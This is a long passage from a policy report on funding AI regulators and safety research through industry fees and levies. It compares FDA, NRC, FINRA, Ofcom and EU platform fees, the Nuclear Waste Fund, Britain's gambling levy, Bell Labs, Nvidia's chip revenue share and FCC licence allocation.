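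A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), gives strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. It covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the peak moved with it.

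The evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs from the fee period, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. But difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, in which case removing the deadline wouldn't make them safer.

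FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

Later data on 222 drugs and biological products the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 suggest the link is real. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as others, after adjustment for other differences. But products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews, so fast reviews weren't necessarily careless.

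Deadlines can also rush a regulator when no fee is involved. Drug approvals surge in December, for example, and drugs approved in these surges have more reported side effects. So the FDA's experience shows that companies can get something they want, in this case speed, by negotiating the terms of their fees, but not that reviewers favour companies because companies pay them. The faster reviews may have made some decisions worse.

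An AI testing body would face the same problem if its funding depended on clearing models within the 30 days Hassabis suggests. It should be able to take longer without losing money. The FDA's proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the agency extend a target date once at its own discretion.

### Nuclear fees and new entrants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must recover almost all of its budget from licence holders and applicants, except for activities that Congress excludes. Congress decides how much the NRC can spend, and the NRC then sets fees to raise that amount. Companies can comment on the fees each year, but they don't negotiate a new agreement every five years, and the NRC's power to charge fees doesn't expire.

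Companies pay a fixed annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor. Companies also pay by the hour for reviews and inspections, at a standard rate of $318 in the 2025 financial year. At that rate, a review that took 100,000 staff hours would cost $31.8 million.

Hourly charges are hardest on a company with a new kind of reactor. It has no electricity to sell yet, and it must pay for the extra time the regulator's staff need to understand an unfamiliar design, without knowing the final bill in advance. Competitors with similar designs can later benefit from what the staff learned. An AI regulator that charged by the hour would likewise charge the most to a new laboratory with an unusual system, and much less to an established developer submitting its fifth similar model.

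The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced this burden by taking most overheads out of the hourly rate for advanced reactors. From October 2025 the rate was $148, so an applicant would pay $14.8 million for the same review. Taxpayers or other licence holders have to cover the remaining $17 million in overheads. The Act also authorised prizes that would repay the fees of the first companies to license certain kinds of advanced reactor, to compensate them for teaching the regulator.

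The failure at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows that a regulator can protect a company's income even when its own fees don't depend on it. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected dangerous cracks and considered ordering a shutdown by the end of the year, but let the plant run until February. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The annual fee was the same either way, but the NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial loss.

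Tax funding hadn't prevented similar problems. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, received its money from Congress and had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put promotion first.

Fees haven't protected the NRC from politicians either. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it could recover. Under such a cap, a slow review would cost the NRC money, as it does at the FDA. The next month, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners.

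### FINRA as a model for AI

FINRA, the private regulator on which Hassabis modelled his proposed testing body, gets almost all its funding from the firms it supervises. Most American brokers that deal with the public must join and pay fees based on their revenue, trading and number of employees. FINRA proposes the fees and files them with the SEC, which can suspend them. The fees have no renewal date, and a member that dislikes a decision can't stop paying and stay in business.

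FINRA's board includes governors from the industry, some of whom the members elect, but governors from outside the industry outnumber them. The roughly 3,200 member firms also don't easily unite against a rule, because their interests differ. A small broker, for example, may want stricter supervision of the large banks that compete with it.

Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies might be a fraud. It didn't investigate the warnings effectively, and Stanford's $7 billion scheme continued until 2009. A committee of FINRA's own board published these findings in 2009.

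The SEC, whose budget Congress sets, did no better in a similar case. It received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 without uncovering his fraud. Two cases can't establish which kind of funding works better, but they make it hard to blame FINRA's failure on the source of its money.

Another criticism concerns FINRA's public records of complaints against brokers. Brokers can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint, for example if it is false. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who had a complaint removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

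A private regulator can also be harder to hold accountable. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover FINRA, so outsiders can't demand its documents as they could from a federal agency. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body with power to keep a model off the market might face the same challenge, so the law would have to let a public agency review its decisions quickly.

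### Charges on online platforms

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, sent out its first invoices for online safety in October 2026. They go to companies with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from the services it regulates, unless less than £10 million of that comes from Britain. Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, accepted this threshold as technology secretary on Ofcom's recommendation. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains the calculation:

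fee = Ofcom's cost × the company's revenue ÷ the revenue of all fee-paying companies

Every company therefore pays the same percentage. Before setting the rate, Ofcom indicated that it would probably be between 0.02 and 0.03 per cent, according to Mondaq. At those rates, a company just over the threshold would pay between £50,000 and £75,000. By law, the fees can't exceed the cost of regulating online safety. If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it adjusts the next year's charge.

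This leaves payers less to negotiate than the American drug law does, but they still have some influence over their fees. Over 40 companies notified Ofcom that they owed fees, and some didn't provide the evidence of revenue it had recommended. A company that sells both regulated and unregulated services has to divide its income between them, and a low estimate of the regulated share reduces its bill and raises everyone else's. A frontier developer that also sells cloud computing or advertising could lower its fee in the same way.

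It is too early to judge whether the fees affect Ofcom's decisions. *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines* (Hoddinott and Storey) reports that by March 2026 Ofcom had imposed six online safety fines totalling around £3 million and received only £55,000, although some payments weren't yet due. In October Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, suggested in *Online Safety Act* (2026) that Parliament make it easier to block sites that don't pay. But most of the fined companies ran pornography sites or other small services, so these cases are little evidence of how Ofcom will treat the large companies that pay most of its costs.

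The European Commission charges very large platforms and search engines a fee under the Digital Services Act. The fee depends on how many people use a service each month and can't exceed 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok argued that the method was unfair because profitable companies paid too much while loss-making rivals with many users paid nothing, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

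On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the companies' fees for 2023 on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company, but the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and member governments can block. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

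The court let the Commission keep the money for the time being and gave it up to 12 months after the judgments became final to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. Without an appeal, that period would have ended in late November 2026. The Commission said the ruling required only a formal correction, and Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

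The case suggests that AI legislators should put the fee formula in the law itself, because companies will sue over its details. They should also be wary of a limit based on net income, which would probably have exempted OpenAI because of its losses, even though OpenAI would have had to pay under Ofcom's revenue formula.

### Who controls the money

These systems all take money from industry, but they give it different amounts of influence over the regulator's budget:

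| Regulator | Who sets the total | Industry's part | Does the power to charge expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug reviews | Congress, through a formula | Negotiates goals and financial terms | Every five years |
| NRC | Congress, in its yearly budget | Comments on the fees | No |
| FINRA | FINRA, under SEC oversight | Elects part of the board | No |
| Ofcom, online safety | Ofcom, limited to its costs | Reports its own revenue | No |
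| European Commission, platforms | The Commission, limited to its costs | Reports users and income; can go to court | No |

The drug industry has the clearest opportunity to change its regulator's behaviour, because it bargains directly with the agency over performance and money together. A fee fixed by statute removes most of that opportunity, but the legislature has to predict how much the regulator will need. If a law fixed an AI office's income at 10 million dollars and testing later cost 30 million, the office would have to ask for a new law, which developers could lobby against.

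The most direct evidence that payment itself affects a regulator's independence comes from banking. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela studied a large American bank regulator funded by fees from the banks it supervised. The fee rate changed at certain bank sizes, so they could compare similar banks that paid different amounts. Banks that paid more received more lenient supervision when the regulator's budget was tight and losing a bank's fee mattered more. This supports giving a fee-funded regulator a reserve, since an agency that can already pay next year's salaries has less reason to please the firms it licenses.

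Annual appropriations end the dependence on fees but give politicians a chance to interfere every year. Starting in December 2015, for example, Congress used spending laws to stop the SEC from finishing a rule on disclosing companies' political donations. A company that wants a weaker AI regulator could lobby for a smaller appropriation or for a similar ban on a particular test.

Separate funding doesn't prevent this either. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve to protect it from annual budget fights, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Secure income also helps only if an agency's leaders want to use it, and that year the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request money for one quarter.

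### A regulator with about five payers

FINRA has 3,200 members, so it can upset one without worrying about its budget. A regulator of frontier AI developers might have only five payers, as New York's oversight office may. Suppose they have 45, 30, 15, 7 and 3 per cent of the revenue and share costs in proportion to it, as under Ofcom's formula. If the regulator wants another 10 million dollars a year for deeper tests, the largest developer has to pay 4.5 million of it. That developer would therefore gain by spending anything less than 4.5 million a year to stop the increase. If 40 developers split the cost equally, each would save only 250,000 dollars a year by stopping it.

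Five companies can agree on a common position in one meeting, while any customers who would benefit from stricter tests would find it hard to organise, as Stigler described. A large number of payers can make a system look more balanced than it is. Ofcom has over 40, but if two or three companies earn most of the revenue, they will pay most of the cost and care most about its budget.

Closing a developer would be harder still. If the largest one lost its licence, the other four would have to cover its 45 per cent share, and their bills would rise by 82 per cent. If the law fixed each company's payment, the regulator would lose almost half its income. In either case, somebody whose support the regulator needs would have a financial reason to oppose the closure. A merger or a developer's departure from the country would have the same effect.

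The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, had this problem on a smaller scale. Fees from savings banks funded it, and Washington Mutual alone paid between 12 and 15 per cent of its budget. Banks could also switch to another regulator, so the office risked losing fees even from healthy banks. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the office hadn't forced the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

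An AI regulator's fees may be too small to give developers much control over it. New York's charge will be trivial for companies with billions in revenue, which could probably gain more by trying to change the law than from any influence the fee gives them. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. It could spend that money whether fees or taxes funded the regulator.

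A licensing law could still remove the most obvious threats to the regulator's independence. It could fix the fee formula and the regulator's budget for several years, and require a reserve large enough to replace the biggest payer's fees for a year. A developer that lost its licence could owe its share for the rest of that year, with the treasury covering any shortfall afterwards. Fines could go to the treasury so the regulator wouldn't profit from imposing them. The law could also spread the cost over more companies, as ControlAI's plan does.

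Regulators would still depend on developers for jobs. Bien and Prasad (*BMJ*, 2016) found that 15 of 26 cancer and blood specialists who had left the FDA's drug-review staff went on to work or consult for the drug industry. AI testers would have fewer possible employers, and an expert who hoped to join one of five laboratories might hesitate to offend it. Higher public salaries and a waiting period before such moves could reduce the temptation, although a long waiting period would also make public jobs less attractive.

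Testers also depend on developers for access to models. British taxpayers pay for the AI Security Institute, but it has relied on voluntary agreements to examine models before their release. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could refuse to hand over its next model, and a larger budget wouldn't help the institute test it. A legal duty to provide access would remove that threat, whoever paid the testers.

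## Whether money earmarked for safety and research reaches it

Since 1983, American reactor owners have paid $21.8 billion into a federal fund for burying their spent fuel. By September 2025 the fund held $51.4 billion, mostly because of interest. The country still had no permanent repository. The charge was fixed and almost everybody paid it, so the failure came between collecting the money and spending it.

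### The American Nuclear Waste Fund

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department of Energy responsible for disposing of spent fuel and made reactor owners pay for it. The fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or 10 dollars a year for a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The department signed contracts to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998. In 1987, Congress restricted the department's search for a repository to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*.

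Nevada fought the choice for decades. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped paying for the project. Utilities went on contributing about 750 million dollars a year. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the totals:

| | 1983 to September 2025 | 2025 financial year |
|---|---|---|
| Received from reactor owners | $21.8bn | $8m |
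| Received from the government for defence waste | $3.8bn | $0 |
| Interest and other income | $37.3bn | $1.9bn |
| Spent | $11.5bn | $22m |

More than a third of the 22 million dollars spent in 2025 came from general taxation, not from the fund.

The federal budget process, not embezzlement, was the obstacle to spending the Nuclear Waste Fund's money. The accounting firm KPMG approved the fund's 2025 accounts, and the only problem it found was weak controls over access to computer systems, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025). *Testimony of David M. Bearden* (Bearden, 2015), given to a House committee, explains that the 1982 Act reserved the fees for nuclear waste but didn't authorise the department to spend them. Congress had to approve the spending separately, and it counted towards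 the limit on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

The fees didn't raise that limit. The government recorded them as a reduction in mandatory spending, a separate part of the budget, in the year it collected them, so it couldn't count the same money again when it later wanted to spend it. Interest didn't raise the limit either, because one part of the government was paying it to another.

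Suppose Congress caps spending on a group of energy programmes at 50 billion dollars, and they already use all of it. To spend 1 billion from the waste fund, Congress has to cut 1 billion from the other programmes, even though the fund holds more than 51 billion. If it leaves the money in the fund, it doesn't have to cut anything, and each year's fees make the deficit look smaller.

The fund holds Treasury securities rather than cash, which means the government borrowed the fees and spent them on other things. To build a repository now, the government would have to raise the money again through taxes or new borrowing.

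The utilities and their state regulators eventually sued. The law required the department to check whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, but the department had abandoned Yucca Mountain and had no other site on which to base its calculation. It estimated that the fund could end up anywhere from 2 trillion dollars short to 4.9 trillion dollars in surplus. In November 2013, a federal appeals court called this range useless and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero. Collection stopped on 16 May 2014. Bearden noted that the White House still included 362 million dollars of fees in its estimate for the 2015 financial year and received none of it.

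Earmarking gave the payers a legal argument for ending the charge, but the ruling didn't get anything built. Utilities have also won damages for the cost of storing fuel that the government failed to collect. These damages come from a general Treasury account, so taxpayers pay for the delay while the fund keeps growing. The government's estimated liability in 2024 was $44.5 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

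Better budget rules wouldn't have persuaded Nevada to accept the waste. Sweden collects a similar fee and keeps the money in a fund outside the state budget, from which an agency pays the company responsible for disposal. Construction of the Swedish repository began in January 2025. But the host municipality had a veto and agreed to the project, so the funding arrangement wasn't the only difference.

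### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling licences used to require companies to contribute to research, education or treatment, but didn't set an amount, and some companies gave as little as £1. The main recipient, the charity GambleAware, received around £50 million a year towards the end of this system.

Many researchers distrusted this arrangement. *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013) reported that gambling researchers depended on the industry for money and data, and that this favoured studies of problem gamblers over those of the industry's products. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the industry, makes the same complaint about the charities that accepted donations. NHS England stopped taking GambleAware's money for its clinics in 2022, partly because some patients didn't want treatment that the industry had paid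 for. GambleAware itself supported a compulsory levy.

The levy took effect in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win. The rates appear in the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*:

| Licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting | 0.5% |
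| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% |

An online casino with a yield of £100 million therefore owes £1.1 million, while a land-based casino with the same yield owes £500,000. According to Public Gaming, companies must pay as a condition of their licence and can lose it if they don't.

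In its first year the levy raised just under £120 million, more than twice what GambleAware had been getting. About 83 per cent came from companies with online licences, as a minister told Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025)). The money divides in fixed proportions:

- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, gets 20 per cent, less a small amount for the Gambling Commission's own research.
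- Health officials in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments get 30 per cent for prevention.
- NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments get 50 per cent for treatment.

The Gambling Commission licenses the companies and collects the levy, but it has little say over the research. The Commission says its levy-funded research budget for 2026–27 is £2.8 million, out of about £24 million for research as a whole. UKRI chooses most of the projects. A company can't withhold its payment because it dislikes a study, and the regulator can't easily steer the money towards studies that make its own work look effective.

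The new system took about a year to start working. Companies had to pay by 1 October 2025, and the government expected prevention grants to be available from the following April, according to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). English health officials awarded £25.4 million of these grants (SBC News, 2026). Some went to charities the industry had previously funded, such as GamCare, but the industry no longer chose the recipients. UKRI's research centre opened in May 2026 (Amusement Network, *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy*, 2026).

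The change left some charities short of money. GambleAware was closing, and permanent funding for treatment wasn't ready. In March 2026 the government invited charities to apply to a temporary fund that it had "rapidly established", according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). NHS England took over commissioning treatment in April, while the government was preparing to abolish it.

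The levy has moved money from the companies to independent funders. It is too early to tell whether the research will reduce gambling harm, or whether UKRI will fund studies that the government finds awkward. Like the companies, the Treasury has an interest in the results, because it earns billions of pounds a year from gambling taxes.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, Americans paid for research through their telephone bills. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, and they paid it a share of their revenue under long-term contracts. Part of this money went to fundamental research at Bell Labs, and regulators generally let the local companies pass the cost on to customers. AT&T's manufacturing arm paid for much of the work on new equipment.

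Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information while working there. A company in a competitive market might have hesitated to pay for this work, because rivals could use much of it. AT&T could wait decades for the benefits, and its customers could not switch to another phone company if research made their calls slightly more expensive.

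AT&T still decided which inventions to use. *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), by the historian Mark Clark, describes how Bell Labs developed magnetic recording in the 1930s, including a telephone answering machine. Managers kept it off the market because they feared customers would stop discussing private matters by telephone if calls could be recorded. A protected AI developer might likewise pay for excellent research but withhold findings that would make customers afraid of its products.

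To settle an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents, including those from Bell Labs, free of charge. Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but had no measurable effect within the industry, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. The case supports a duty to publish safety research, but it suggests that publication helps less where a licence keeps out the firms that could use the results.

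AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle another antitrust case, and lost the income they had provided for research. Bell Labs survived the breakup, and in 1996 AT&T spun most of it off with its equipment business as part of Lucent, which later merged with the French company Alcatel. *Nature* reported that by 2008 only four scientists at the labs still worked on basic physics. Bad management and the telecommunications crash after 2000 contributed to this decline, along with the end of the monopoly.

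### Shared research institutes for electricity and gas

Electric utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972, partly to head off a Senate proposal for a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. Membership was voluntary, but state regulators usually let utilities recover their contributions from customers. EPRI also did safety research. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, it set up a centre to work out what had gone wrong and share the lessons with other plants.

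The money became less secure in the 1990s, when states prepared to let electricity suppliers compete. A utility could no longer be sure of passing research costs on to customers, and its new competitors benefited from shared research as much as it did. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, reported in *Changes in Electricity-Related R&D Funding* (1996) that utilities had cut their research spending by about a third since 1993. EPRI survived, partly by letting members choose which programmes to pay for. This made membership more attractive but left less money for long-term work that no single utility wanted to fund.

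The Gas Research Institute had a more secure source of income. From 1978, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let interstate pipelines collect a surcharge for it of around a cent and a half per thousand cubic feet of gas. A home that burned 70,000 cubic feet a year paid about a dollar. At its height, the surcharge raised roughly $200 million a year. The industry proposed a research plan, and FERC reviewed it and the budget each year.

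The institute helped develop more efficient furnaces and ways to extract gas from coal seams. Coal-seam gas grew from almost nothing in the early 1980s to about 7 per cent of American gas production in 2000. A federal tax credit also encouraged drilling, so the institute was only partly responsible for that growth.

Competition gradually made the surcharge unworkable. In 1992 FERC required pipelines to separate transporting gas from selling it, which let customers shop around. A pipeline that added the surcharge might lose business to one that didn't, or have to cut its price to compensate. In 1998 FERC approved a settlement that phased the surcharge out by 2004. The institute merged with another research organisation in 2000, and its successor had to raise more of its money from voluntary contributions and contracts.

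A charge on a small group of AI developers could have the same problem if their customers could switch to exempt developers or foreign models. The gas surcharge would have lasted longer if every competing supplier had owed it. Britain's levy avoids much of this problem because it covers every company licensed to serve British gamblers, wherever it is based, although unlicensed gambling sites don't pay.

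### The government's share of chip sales to China

The US government has already collected money in return for AI-related licences, though not to fund safety. In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the H20, a less powerful chip made for China, in exchange for export licences. AMD accepted the same terms.

No regulation required the payment as of the end of that month, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it hadn't shipped them any chips. China then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's licensed sales had reached only about 50 million dollars by its November filing, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's share would have been 7.5 million dollars, and it is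 unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the port. A 15 per cent share of revenue has the same weakness, since it bears no relation to the cost of reviewing a licence application. But Nvidia, the obvious company to sue, had a reason not to because it wanted the licences.

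For the more powerful H200, Trump raised the share to 25 per cent in December 2025, and the government changed how it collects the money. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the export licence requires them to pass through the United States for inspection. They therefore owe a 25 per cent tariff on entry, as Nvidia explained in a filing. The Constitution allows tariffs on imports, which makes this charge easier to defend. A court could still decide that, because the detour is compulsory, the tariff is in effect a tax on exports.

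An American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's 89 billion dollars of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the next quarter, sales of the H200 and related chips to China reached 2.4 billion dollars. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

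There is no official total for the tariff, so these sales allow only a rough estimate. The government collected at most about 820 million dollars, assuming Nvidia paid 25 per cent of the full price on every one of these sales in the two quarters. The true amount could be smaller, because the tariff might apply to a lower price than Chinese customers paid, and some of the chips may not have been H200s.

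It could also be larger. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If Nvidia's reported sales had covered all of them, each would have cost about $5,500, far less than the normal price of an H200. So Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue from many of these chips, even though they could already have passed through American customs.

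The tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. No law reserves any of it for AI safety. At 820 million dollars, the revenue would have covered the combined budgets of the British, European and American public AI bodies for more than five years. Congress could earmark it. A 1935 law already sets aside an amount equal to 30 per cent of customs receipts for the Department of Agriculture, which uses most of it for child nutrition.

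But this tariff would be a poor source of income for a safety institute. The tariff's revenue went from nothing to perhaps 600 million dollars in a quarter, and may now return to nothing. The institute would also gain from every extra chip the government let China buy, so if its experts thought those sales were dangerous, they would have to argue for cutting their own budget.

### Turning a charge into a working research programme

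A law that created an AI safety levy could also authorise the testing institute and research funders to spend the money as it came in. Congress would then avoid the main fault of the Nuclear Waste Fund, because the new receipts and spending would enter the budget together. Lawmakers would give up some control, so they might reasonably want an annual audit and a limit on how much the institute could save.

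Congress can repeal even permanent spending authority. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave oil and gas research $50 million a year, without an annual vote, from federal royalties, which are payments for extracting publicly owned resources. Congress repealed the programme in December 2013 as part of a budget deal, several years before it was due to end. A safety fund with a few years of spending in reserve could at least keep paying for experiments already under way until they were finished, provided that Congress didn't take the reserve too.

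Choosing which research to fund would be harder in AI than in gambling. UKRI can draw on scientists in medicine, psychology and economics who have never worked for a betting company. The AI safety field is much smaller, and many of its best reviewers work, have worked or hope to work for a frontier developer. An independent funder could ask developers which experiments are technically possible but exclude them from the final decision. It could also include experts from fields such as computer security and aviation safety, who would know less about AI models but have fewer ties to the developers.

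If the levy were charged on the previous year's revenue, like Britain's gambling levy, the institute would know early how much it could spend. But revenue can still fall. In April 2026 the British government raised its tax on online casino games from 21 to 40 per cent, which could push some customers to illegal sites and shrink the base for the gambling levy. An AI law could set a budget in advance and adjust the rate each year to raise that amount, as Ofcom does with its fees. A fall in revenue would then increase the rate instead of forcing the institute to dismiss staff.

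Finally, a legislature can obey an earmark and still cancel out much of its effect. Several American states reserve lottery profits for schools, but they can then spend less on schools from ordinary taxes. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) estimated that an extra dollar of earmarked profit increased school spending by only 50 to 70 cents. If an AI levy had the same effect, the 40.5 million dollars that a 0.03 per cent rate might raise would increase safety funding by only 20 to 28 million.

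Congress limited this problem at the FDA by letting the agency collect drug fees only if its tax funding stayed above a minimum. An AI law could do the same for the existing testing centre and for government research grants. The minimum would have to rise with inflation, or it would protect less each year. The penalty for falling below it would also need thought, because stopping the levy whenever Congress cut the tax money would leave the institute with neither.

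## What happened when governments gave valuable rights to a few firms

A government has to decide who gets the licence or the cheap compute before it can tax the rent or attach conditions to it. It can judge the applicants, draw lots, sell to the highest bidder, or favour firms already in the market. Governments have tried all of these with other scarce rights, and the method affected who kept the rent, how much firms wasted trying to win it, and how hard it was to let competitors in later.

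### Import licences in India and Turkey

In the 1960s, India and Turkey required licences for many imports and issued too few to meet demand. Licensed importers could therefore sell foreign goods for far more than they cost. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Anne Krueger estimated these gains by comparing prices at different stages of the goods' journey.

Krueger had 1968 prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of Turkey's imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger assumed that a 50 per cent markup would cover the wholesalers' normal costs, bringing the total cost to about 2,164 million. The remaining 1,404 million was the value of the import licences, or 2.6 times what the goods had cost on arrival. Imports equalled 6 per cent of national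 income, so if the sample was typical, licence rents came to about 15 per cent of national income.

The Indian estimate is rougher. An official committee reported that import licences were worth between 100 and 500 per cent of their face value. Krueger cautiously used 75 per cent, which gave a rent of 10.3 billion rupees in 1964, or 5.1 per cent of national income. Adding rents from price controls, rationed credit, railways and public investment raised the total to 7.3 per cent. She left out the licences companies needed in order to invest, because she had no good way to value them.

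These figures measure the value of the licences. As the economist Henderson points out, Krueger didn't estimate how much of that value firms wasted competing for them. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the waste at 30 to 45 per cent of India's output in 1980–81, but they also counted controls on capital, labour and domestic goods, and they assumed that firms spent the full value of every rent to get it. In Tullock's contest, by comparison, five equal firms together spend 80 per cent of the prize.

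The rules for allocating licences determined what firms wasted money on. Where officials gave manufacturers import licences in proportion to the size of their factories, a company could gain by expanding its factory even if it couldn't import enough materials for its existing machines. A government that rationed chips according to data-centre capacity would likewise give developers a reason to build data centres they couldn't fill.

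Where officials divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers entered the business. Where they used their own judgement, firms paid for trips to the capital, opened offices there, bribed officials or offered them jobs after retirement.

### Radio spectrum in the United States

Mobile phone companies need exclusive rights to radio frequencies, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses. In the early 1980s the FCC offered two cellular licences in each city. It reserved one for a local telephone company and held hearings to choose among the applicants for the other.

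The FCC judged applicants for cellular licenses mainly by how much of the city they would cover. According to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, it received nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets, and one company that applied in all 30 sent 240 cartons of binders. A hearing could cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars and often took more than a year. People involved remembered the FCC deciding some cases by a difference of one transmitter site. The telephone companies usually had fewer rivals and settled among themselves, and most started selling service before their competitors.

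In 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for cellular licences in the smaller cities. Applying became so cheap that companies sprang up to copy the same application for thousands of customers. Bazelon, Beider and Moore report in *Where Do We Go From Here?* that the FCC eventually received nearly 400,000 applications. The winners included a plumber, a welder and an accountant. Many winners sold their licences to phone companies without building anything, and some made tens of millions of dollars. The phone companies still paid for the licences, but the money went to the lottery winners.

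Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. According to Gregson, in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, the FCC gave these average times for each method:

| Method | Days from application to licence | Who first got the licence's value |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 720 | The chosen applicant, minus what it spent on the hearing |
| Lottery | 412 | The winner, who could resell the licence |
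| Auction | 233 | Mostly the Treasury |

The FCC was asking Congress for more auction powers at the time, and the averages cover different services in different years. Some cases took far longer than average. Ten years after companies applied to a lottery for the Portland area, nobody had a final licence (FCC 1996).

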